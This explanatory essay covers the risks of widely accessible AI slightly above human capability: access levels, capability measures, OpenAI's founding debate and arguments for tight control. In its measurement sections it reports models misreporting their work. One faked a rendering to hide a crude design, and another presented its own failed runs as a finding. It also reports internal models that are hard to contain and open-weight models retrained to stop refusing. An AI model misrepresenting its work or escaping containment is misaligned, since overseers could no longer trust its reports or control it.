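# Risks of widely accessible AI slightly above human capability

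## What the question is and how it arose

An AI model is a computer program that learns its abilities from data instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Its weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it has learned, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The best models of 2026 outdo skilled people at many kinds of mental work, and people disagree about who should be able to use them. Wide access means that almost anyone can use a model, through a public service or by downloading it. Tight control means that only the developer, a government or a vetted group can use it, and the developer guards the weights. Some think wide access is dangerous in a way that tight control is not. Others think that tight control is the greater danger, that it works only for a while, or that nobody can hold such models safely.

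The dispute concerns AI systems slightly above human level, which do better than most or all skilled people at many mental tasks but are not so far ahead that human institutions could do nothing against them. The boundaries of this range are unclear because AI ability is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, found that some models can answer expert-level science questions but still make mistakes when counting the objects in a picture.

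### Why the level just above human gets separate attention

The main question about an AI system far above human level is what the system itself will do. If it can out-plan every company and government, it hardly matters whose computers it runs on, because its owner would be as unable to correct it as anyone else.

When an AI system is nearer to human level, the harm it causes depends on who uses it and how fast everyone else reacts. The system does roughly what its user asks, to the standard of a good professional, and the rest of society can still respond. For example, a software firm can fix the flaw that a hacker used, and a health agency can trace an outbreak.

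The two questions overlap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, treats misuse by people and loss of control over a model as risks that developers face at the same time. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that the strongest internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field but are already difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. The sources are anonymous and the tests are unpublished. But if the sources are right, control can fail while a system is still only slightly above human capability, and the question of who holds it becomes less important earlier than a strict separation of the two questions suggests.

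### The claim under test

Anyone who thinks wide access is dangerous already at this level, and not only at some later one, relies on three things:

1. Such a system can lift an ordinary person to expert ability.
2. Defences may not yet have adapted to a world with so many more experts in it.
3. Copies of the system soon become cheap.

The early evidence on expert ability was only suggestive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies put extra safeguards on models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These results were a good reason for caution, but they did not show that the models gave novices such help.

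The part of the question about defences concerns timing. A software flaw is of little use to an attacker once users have installed the fix, so the danger lies in the period after the new ability arrives and before the fixes are in place. The length of that period might vary by field.

Training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. An ability that a few laboratories had can therefore spread to many people at once, a process known as proliferation.

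The claim depends on all of these conditions. If the system makes experts faster but doesn't help novices, few new attackers appear. If defenders adapt first, there may be many attackers, but they mostly fail. If copies stay rare, the problem is a small number of powerful holders, which calls for different remedies.

### Levels of access

The terms "open" and "closed" are too coarse for this argument. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, and describes an underlying tension between concentrating power and limiting risk. Four levels are enough to describe most of the dispute.

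| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and automated systems | Change, restrict or shut down the model, and watch everything it does |
| Vetted partners | Organisations that the developer has checked | Choose who gets in, monitor their use and revoke their access |
| Public service with safeguards | Almost anyone | Refuse or redirect requests, ban users, repair the model for everybody at once, withdraw it |
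| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Test and alter the model before release; afterwards, offer updates and ask websites to take copies down |

A single model can be offered at two of these levels. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold under two names. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing defensive or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. When Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, in June, it routed questions on certain risky topics to a weaker model rather than simply refusing them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes affected harmless requests. Legitimate researchers could therefore get the weaker model's answers.

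Researchers call this kind of arrangement structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it, the developer offers a model's abilities through an interface it controls, so it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission. These controls depend on the model's weights staying on the developer's machines.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, and nobody can recall it once it is released. A user can retrain it on harmful examples until it stops refusing, or delete the parts of the code that block misuse. Websites that host models can remove a dangerous one, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual users but a weak one for determined people, who can find a copy elsewhere. Because the developer can do little after release, its best chance to prevent misuse comes before. Removing dangerous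 material from the training data can make a model ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though the model may lose some useful knowledge too.

Open weights also allow uses that a closed model, which people can reach only through its developer, does not. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to a company. Speakers of a minority language can adapt one to their language when no large firm would bother to, and outside researchers can study in detail how the model works.

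The more guarded levels are not always safer, for two reasons. First, theft can move a model from the most guarded level to the least guarded without anyone deciding to release it. There was no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers. Second, the safety of internal use depends on how well the developer controls its own systems. Unreleased models caused some of the most serious safety incidents of 2026, including a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

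### Three terms

*Uplift* is how much a system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task beyond what their existing tools allow. Suppose a hundred untrained people try to break into a practice computer using search engines and textbooks, and five succeed. Another hundred also have an AI model, and thirty succeed. The uplift is 25 percentage points, or a sixfold increase, and the two measures give rather different impressions. Reporting only the thirty successes would overstate the model's effect, because about five of them would probably have happened without it.

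*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. If a company publishes the weights of a model that writes convincing scam letters, and an equally good one has been free to download for half a year, the new release adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues point out a weakness in this reasoning, which is that a series of small additions can amount to a large one. Each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so a developer could justify every release individually without being able to justify the total risk they add.

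The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, once both have it. A program that finds flaws in software is at first equally useful to attackers and to the company that makes the software. The company can then repair its product, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the company missed. Google's flaw-finding system Big Sleep reportedly stopped a real attack in 2025 by finding the flaw in time. In biology, one study that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. The right level of access for a model that is good at programming may therefore be wrong for one that is good at virology, which makes it hard to choose a level for a model that is good at both.

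### The debate over OpenAI's founding idea

The argument about access began before any such model existed. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would use the first general AI for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and the one "that seems the safest". Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn largely from a later lawsuit. The messages show that the founders saw wide access to AI as a safety measure in itself.

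The laboratory was OpenAI, which published its founding statement on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). The version now on the company's website describes AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the press release that day with the words "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording. Much of the dispute since then has been about how widely AI can be distributed safely.

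Musk and Altman gave their reasons in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said that some people wanted many AIs and others wanted few, and he thought many was probably better. Altman feared a single entity "a million times more powerful than any human". Levy asked whether free access would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones. He said many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a lone dominant AI if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

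This argument assumes that the AIs are roughly equal in ability, as Greg Brockman, another founder, acknowledged to a fact-checker a few months later. It also assumes that many well-meaning users can stop a few hostile ones who have the same tools. That depends on the offence-defence balance, and neither Musk nor Altman explained in the interview why it would favour defence. The founders had private reservations. In November 2015, Altman had proposed requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

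The blogger Scott Alexander replied on 17 December with *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He asked readers to imagine people in the 1920s who were so afraid of one nation monopolising the atomic bomb that they invented a bomb anyone could build from car parts and mailed the instructions to every household. In this scenario, the slightest mistake in assembly would destroy a hemisphere.

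He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who switches it on as soon as it works. Dr. Amoral is faster because skipping the tests saves years. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can use them without waiting for the tests, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

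How much this matters depends on how fast AI passes through the human range. Alexander feared a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in which a machine as clever as a cow on 1 January has, by 1 February, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and begun building a ring around the sun. His main evidence was evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. If the human range is that narrow, adding hardware might carry a machine straight across it. Ordinary people would then have almost no time with AIs of roughly human ability, and handing them out would achieve nothing. He also worried about control, because software seldom does what its makers intended the first time, and tests on a weak system might show little about how a strong one would behave.

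Alexander was also not very worried about the opposite danger, that one company or country would gain too much power through AI. He argued that Microsoft had once looked set to dominate computing until rivals overtook it, that governments break up companies that grow too strong, and that the United States had mostly failed to exploit its few years as the only nuclear power. These are the weakest arguments in the essay, since they rely on governments noticing in time. But he conceded that if AI moved slowly from below human level to above it, the world would probably contain many AIs of about equal strength. In that case it would matter who controlled them, and OpenAI's approach would make the most sense.

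The founders read the post and agreed among themselves that spreading AI as widely as possible, which they had promised to do three weeks earlier, need not mean giving away the technology. A correspondent sent the post to Musk on 2 January 2016. Within the hour Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that sharing the science was still right for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange eight years later, when Musk was suing the company.

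The evidence on speed so far supports the founders' view more than Alexander's. An unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Mills reported in November 2026, but this came almost eleven years after Alexander's post and followed a long series of gradually better models from competing companies. A jump could still come, and Amodei wants the law to set speed limits so that AI systems do not fully take over the work of improving themselves. Alexander's concession also depended on the AIs being easy to control, and nobody can say with confidence that they are.

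### The situation in December 2026

Anyone can now use Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public model, with its safeguards on. Anthropic and OpenAI have much more powerful models that they have not released, and some of their employees think such models should never be released. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures catch up. Open-weight models trail closed models by some months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the best of them are about three months behind on a general index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a lag of six to seven months on computer security. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the same scores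 earlier in private.

Views on this question fall into four groups. Supporters of tight control want the strongest models to stay with their developers, governments or vetted users, because one malicious person with expert help could do more damage than many careful people could undo. Supporters of wide access think it is more dangerous to leave such power with a few companies and states, and expect a public equipped with these models to defend itself. A third group would restrict access temporarily, to give defenders a head start before copies spread anyway. A fourth thinks neither restricted nor wide access is safe, because even the developers cannot reliably control these systems, and wants developers to slow down or stop building them.

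## How "slightly above human" is measured

All four groups are arguing about systems slightly above human level. To measure that level, a researcher has to choose the people to compare the system with, the tasks, and how much time, money and equipment each side gets. Changing any of these choices can change whether the system counts as above human level.

### People, tasks and conditions

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a framework for testing AI against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A model could beat nearly everyone in that sample at finding software flaws, because most of them have never tried. A bank would learn little about its risk from that result, because the people who attack banks already have that skill. Professionals are harder to beat, especially if they know the particular job. A freelancer seeing a task for the first time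 is slower than an employee who has done it for years.

The choice of tasks can change which model comes first. The research group Epoch AI combines many standard tests into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software tests alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra scored 164.

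Test conditions make an even larger difference. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that without this step, Astra solves half of the problems that take a person around 15 to 40 minutes. With written reasoning and tools, the best public models complete half of a different set of tasks that take a skilled person about a day.

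The comparison also depends on the conditions people work under. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, let people use AI assistants on one group of its tasks. People with such help finish sooner, which makes the task look easier and the model less impressive. "Human level" may now mean the level of a person with a chatbot, so studies need to state whether the people they tested had AI help.

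### Percentiles of skilled adults

The best-known scale is *Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the breadth of a human mind. The scale ranks a system by the share of skilled adults it can match.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Ordinary software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
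| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system also counts as either narrow or general. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a narrow Virtuoso. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the general systems of about 2024 had reached only the Emerging level on this scale. They also object to dividing breadth into just two categories. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out their alternative, which has five degrees based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

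On this scale, "slightly above human" runs from Expert to the bottom of Superhuman, across many tasks but not all. The scale can't separate slightly above human from far above, because percentiles rank performers without measuring the gaps between them. A chess program that barely beats the world champion is Superhuman, and so is one that the champion could not beat in a thousand games. Human institutions might cope with a hacker slightly better than the best person alive and be helpless against one who is far better, but both would be rated Superhuman (level 5).

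### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult instead. It uses a standard theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of test results, to divide the mind into ten abilities, each counting for 10 per cent of the score. These include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision, hearing and speed. A system that matches the educated adult on all ten scores 100 per cent. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

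The individual scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Adding up the scores lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) penalises unevenness instead, which lowers GPT-5's total to roughly 24 per cent. Neither total is wrong, since they reflect different opinions about how much a missing ability should lower the score.

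A more basic problem for the question of access is that the scale stops at 100 per cent. The mathematics section runs from arithmetic to calculus, so a model that proves new theorems gets the same ten points as a good student. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level cognition, not specialised know-how with economic value, but an attacker would want specialised know-how from a model. A system could score well below 100 per cent because it cannot form lasting memories, and still have more knowledge of how to break into a power station than almost anyone.

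### Time horizons

METR's measure has no such ceiling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in programming and AI research. A task's difficulty is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits numbers differing by large multiples. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

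P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and, for simplicity, b = 1. It has an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour one.

In early 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

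The 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary between tasks, even when the average is about half. When METR looked at tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than the regular staff would be.

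The pace of improvement is better established than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. With an error that large, the true value of the reported 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

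Long tasks cause most of the difficulty because paying experts to do them is expensive. The January version of METR's test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for one model on that test, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The steps on the scale are also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

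It is also unclear how far these results apply to messier work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can mark most of them. The November update added some that need judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because the companies define tasks differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

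### Years of experience

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts computer security tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. The lowest levels include apprentice tasks, and the highest level consists of expert tasks, which require more than ten years of experience. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models completed about half of the apprentice tasks on average in 2025, up from 9 per cent in late 2023, and that the first model able to complete expert tasks also appeared in 2025.

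The scale from apprentice to expert is probably the easiest to connect with danger, because it roughly indicates how many people could already do the same thing. Many people could do apprentice-level work, and far fewer have ten years' experience. But the scale was designed for humans, who can nearly always do the apprentice work if they can do the expert work. Models started completing expert tasks while still failing many of the easy ones. A model's first success at expert level also shows only that it can do such a task, not that it can do so reliably.

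AISI also calculates time horizons for security tasks, and in 2026 the tasks became too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). AISI's researchers said that without the limit, success rates would have been too high to calculate a horizon. The published trend therefore depends partly on how much computing AISI allowed, and an attacker with money could use more.

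### One system, several verdicts

The results from late 2026 cannot be placed on a single scale. Mills reported in November that an unreleased version of Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, after helping to solve long-standing open problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, credits Claude Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics.

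The same models do much worse at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index is a collection of real freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but the strongest public model still falls short of the professional on most projects.

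Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes some failures of earlier models. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5 produced a much better ring than previous models, but the prongs holding the stone looked amateurish. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. An automated judge gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that human judges did, partly because spotting such a fake requires opening the file and looking at the geometry. The index also fits badly with time horizons, since models were no worse at projects that had taken people longer and still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

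Epoch AI gave models the tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked them by the standard it applies to employees. The best score in October was 65 per cent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure, because an editor would have sent all of those pieces back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying.

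Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. Two features of the test make this result less damning. Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, so the test leaves out at least one thing that models can do. The standard is also demanding, since it requires familiarity with how one organisation likes things done.

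Whether a single score would put Fable 5.2 slightly above human depends almost entirely on how the score weights different skills. In physics it has done what no physicist had managed, but as an animator it would struggle to keep its clients. Even a carefully built average can mislead. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score roughly the same on Epoch's general index, but Fable was 17 points better at Epoch's actual work.

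The unevenness arises because developers improve models by letting them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successes, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and warned that it may not extend to other fields. That possible limit offers little reassurance about hacking, because it is also easy to check whether a break-in worked.

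### Speed, copies and price

All these measures concern the quality of a piece of work. But a user can run as many copies of a model as they can pay for, at any hour, which can let a system of merely human quality do things no human can.

Mowshowitz gives the price of Fable 5.2 as $40 per million output tokens. A job that produces half a million tokens therefore costs $20, plus a smaller charge for the text the model reads. The model runs two and a half times as fast for double the price. An experienced security consultant costs far more, and nobody can hire five hundred of them at short notice.

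Running many copies also makes up for unreliability. Suppose one attempt at breaking into a system has a 10 per cent chance of success. Twenty independent attempts have an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of at least one success, and at $20 each they cost $400. This works only if the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success, which is easy with a break-in and hard with a research plan. In METR's test, GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on every attempt, and all twenty copies would have failed those tasks too.

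METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. This rule makes sense for measuring difficulty, but it leaves out how much a thousand copies of a model can accomplish. If a model is as good as one competent reviewer, a thousand copies can check a thousand programs for common mistakes overnight, which no single person could do.

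*Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes an extreme case in which large numbers of AIs, each better than the top human expert, run at a hundred times human speed and coordinate extremely well. Human institutions would have little chance of keeping up. Current systems are well short of that, but buying more computers would close part of the gap, so a system can leave the "slightly above human" range without becoming more intelligent.

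### Measuring for danger

An employer needs someone who can do the whole job, whereas a criminal needs a model only for the parts they can't do themselves. To illustrate, the person and the model can each be given an invented score out of ten for each of the four steps in an extortion scheme.

| Step | Person alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a victim | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Find a flaw in their software | 1 | 9 | 9 |
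| Write the attack | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Collect the money | 6 | 3 | 6 |

If the scheme is only as good as its weakest step, the person alone scores 1 and the model alone scores 3. Together they score 6, because each step is done by whichever of them is better at it. The model's average score of 6.25 doesn't affect this result. Making the model worse at choosing victims would lower its average without changing anything for the criminal, while making it worse at finding flaws would matter a great deal.

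This is why the danger depends on an AI's strongest relevant ability, not its average ability. Even an exceptional ability adds nothing if the user already has it, or if neither the user nor the AI can complete another necessary step. A plan that requires careful manual work in a laboratory may still fail however good the AI's advice is.

The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's test are therefore weak guides to misuse. They measure whether a model can deliver complete, polished work, which is evidence about jobs and about whether a model could carry out a long plan without human help. But few attackers care about polish, and many can tolerate failure. In the time-horizon example above, the model with a two-hour horizon still has a 10 per cent chance of completing an 18-hour task, which might be enough for a thief even though it is too low to be useful to an employer.

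Horizons and AISI's levels show how quickly a dangerous field is changing, and they are more useful when they cover that field itself. Neither measures how much a particular kind of person gains from the model. The best measure of that is uplift, which researchers can test on a safe imitation of the harmful task. These trials are slow and expensive, and a new model may appear before the old one's results do. They also have to match the conditions of a real attack, with a realistic budget and as many attempts as an attacker could make. For an open-weight model, that means testing a copy retrained not to refuse harmful requests.

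## The case for keeping such systems under tight control

The argument for tight control starts from a mismatch between ability and will. Almost nobody who could kill thousands of people wants to, and almost nobody who wants to could manage it. An AI system slightly above human level might supply the missing skill. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Few people now have both the ability and the will to do mass harm.
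2. An assistant of near-expert ability removes the ability barrier.
3. If almost anyone can use the assistant, some users will have the will.
4. Society cannot undo some of the resulting harms, or defend against them in time.
5. Limiting access keeps the number of people with both ability and will low.

The argument holds even if nearly all AI users are harmless and defenders stop nearly every attack, as long as the few attacks that get through do enough damage.

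### From Bill Joy to Dario Amodei

Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological programmes had usually been large operations. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, so individuals and small groups could use them to cause what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable, and that ethical guidelines and oversight were a better answer.

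Joy's version is incomplete, because knowledge in a scientific journal is of little use to someone who can't understand it. A capable AI system could make that knowledge usable by explaining each step and answering questions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody can put a ball back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

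Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines a world where one needs only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have worked out the reason. After a few cities had been destroyed, the authorities might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot. This is Bostrom's optimistic version, and in the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

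Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. At present, police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing serious harm, and countries cannot dependably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

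In Bostrom's account, the more damage one attack can do, the less easy it has to be before the world is in danger. An AI system could therefore matter a great deal even if an attack remained difficult. Bostrom's general remedy is real-time surveillance of everybody, which few people would want. A milder proposal is to let a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone. Closed AI models follow the same pattern, and part of the appeal of tight control is that watching a few models seems less oppressive than watching everyone. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction and warned about the harms of relying too heavily on governance.

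Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, applies the argument to AI and suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and therefore a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. The letters killed five people (CTC Sentinel, 2026). Amodei fears that "a genius in everyone's pocket" would give an angry loner a virologist's skills without a virologist's reasons for restraint.

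Amodei thinks a model could guide an average person through a long process over weeks or months, rather than just supply facts, and correct mistakes along the way, much as technical support helps somebody fix a computer. He reports that Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the total risk over millions of people and several years.

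He favors milder measures than tight control as defined here. Anthropic sells its models to the public with safeguards against dangerous uses, and he wants laws requiring other companies to take precautions too. His argument clearly supports guarding the weights, but whether it also supports denying the public access to a model depends on how well the safeguards work.

### The nuclear comparison

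The most developed programme for this kind of control appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. It proposes that a technology with both civilian and military uses should spread freely if it favours defence, but not if it favours offence and could cause a catastrophe. It places biology and attacks on critical infrastructure in the second group. A new virus can spread faster than scientists can develop a vaccine. Power and water systems may run for years or decades with known flaws because operators can't interrupt service or the software's maker has gone out of business.

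The plan treats states and terrorists differently. States respond to threats, so each could deter the others from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Terrorists are less predictable, so the plan aims to limit what they can do. It borrows from earlier controls on weapons of mass destruction.

| Target of control | Precedent | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Export controls on enriched uranium and chemical ingredients | Licences for advanced chips, inspections and action against smuggling |
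| Information | Secrecy about how to make weapons | Protection of model weights and research from theft and leaks |
| Services | DNA companies that screen orders for known pathogens | Models that refuse dangerous requests, and checks on who the customers are |

Some of the controls would be built into the chips. A chip could work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. That is usually enough to identify the country, so the chip could shut down if a smuggler had moved it. Chips could also need regular permission to keep working, which would let their maker disable them remotely.

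Hendrycks and colleagues oppose publishing the weights of the most advanced American models. They also oppose a single government project that would try to monopolise superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), because rivals would see it as a threat and attack it. Their version of tight control leaves several holders who guard their systems and can sabotage one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that eliminating a rival's programme might not be feasible, because the two leading AI powers, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons. Even if the threat of sabotage failed to deter rivals, the measures against terrorists could survive, since no government wants terrorists to have a plague. But those measures need every country with a leading developer to cooperate, because one published set of weights would defeat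 them.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose a billion people use a system and 100 of them, or one in ten million, are intent on mass harm. Each makes one attempt, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the system and a 1 in 100 chance with it.

The expected number of successful attempts at mass harm is N × w × p, where N is the number of people, w is the share willing to try, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

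| Who is counted | People intent on harm | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion people without the system | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| A billion people with the system | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 people with the system | 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 0.00001 |

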